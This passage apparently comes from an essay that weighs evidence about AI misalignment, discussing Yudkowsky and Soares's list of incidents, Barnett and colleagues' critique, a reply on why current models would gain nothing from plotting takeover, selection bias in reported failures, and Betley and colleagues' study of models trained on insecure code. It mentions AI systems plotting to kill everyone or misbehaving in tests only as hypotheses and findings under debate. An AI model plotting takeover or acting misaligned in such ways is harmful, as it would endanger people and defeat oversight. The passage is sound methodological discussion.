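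The same commenter doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares expected to see bad cases so early, and thinks those cases did not make them much more pessimistic. On this account, they did not update unfairly, but it is hard to see how the incidents on their list could look just like what their theory predicts if it did not lead them to expect such incidents yet. Barnett and colleagues similarly complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain every new finding after the fact as compatible with their theory.

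But Barnett and colleagues also count evidence one-sidedly. They point out that millions of people use AI every day, yet we rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone. They consider such plotting the most natural prediction of the pessimistic theory. S.K. replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing from such a plot. If S.K. is right, both theories predict that present models won't plot to kill everyone, and the absence of such plots is weak evidence for either.

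The cases that reach the public are also a selected sample. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in a footnote that Claude appears so often in their examples because Anthropic is the only company that sets up the relevant tests, so readers shouldn't conclude that Claude is worse than other models. The same caution applies to the whole list, because researchers look for failures and journalists report them, while few people publish ordinary helpful conversations. The list can therefore show that these failures happen, but not how often.

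A fairer count would include every outcome of tests that researchers chose before seeing any results. This can make a large difference, as it did when Betley and colleagues tested models trained on insecure code, first with questions they had selected and then with questions they had fixed in advance.
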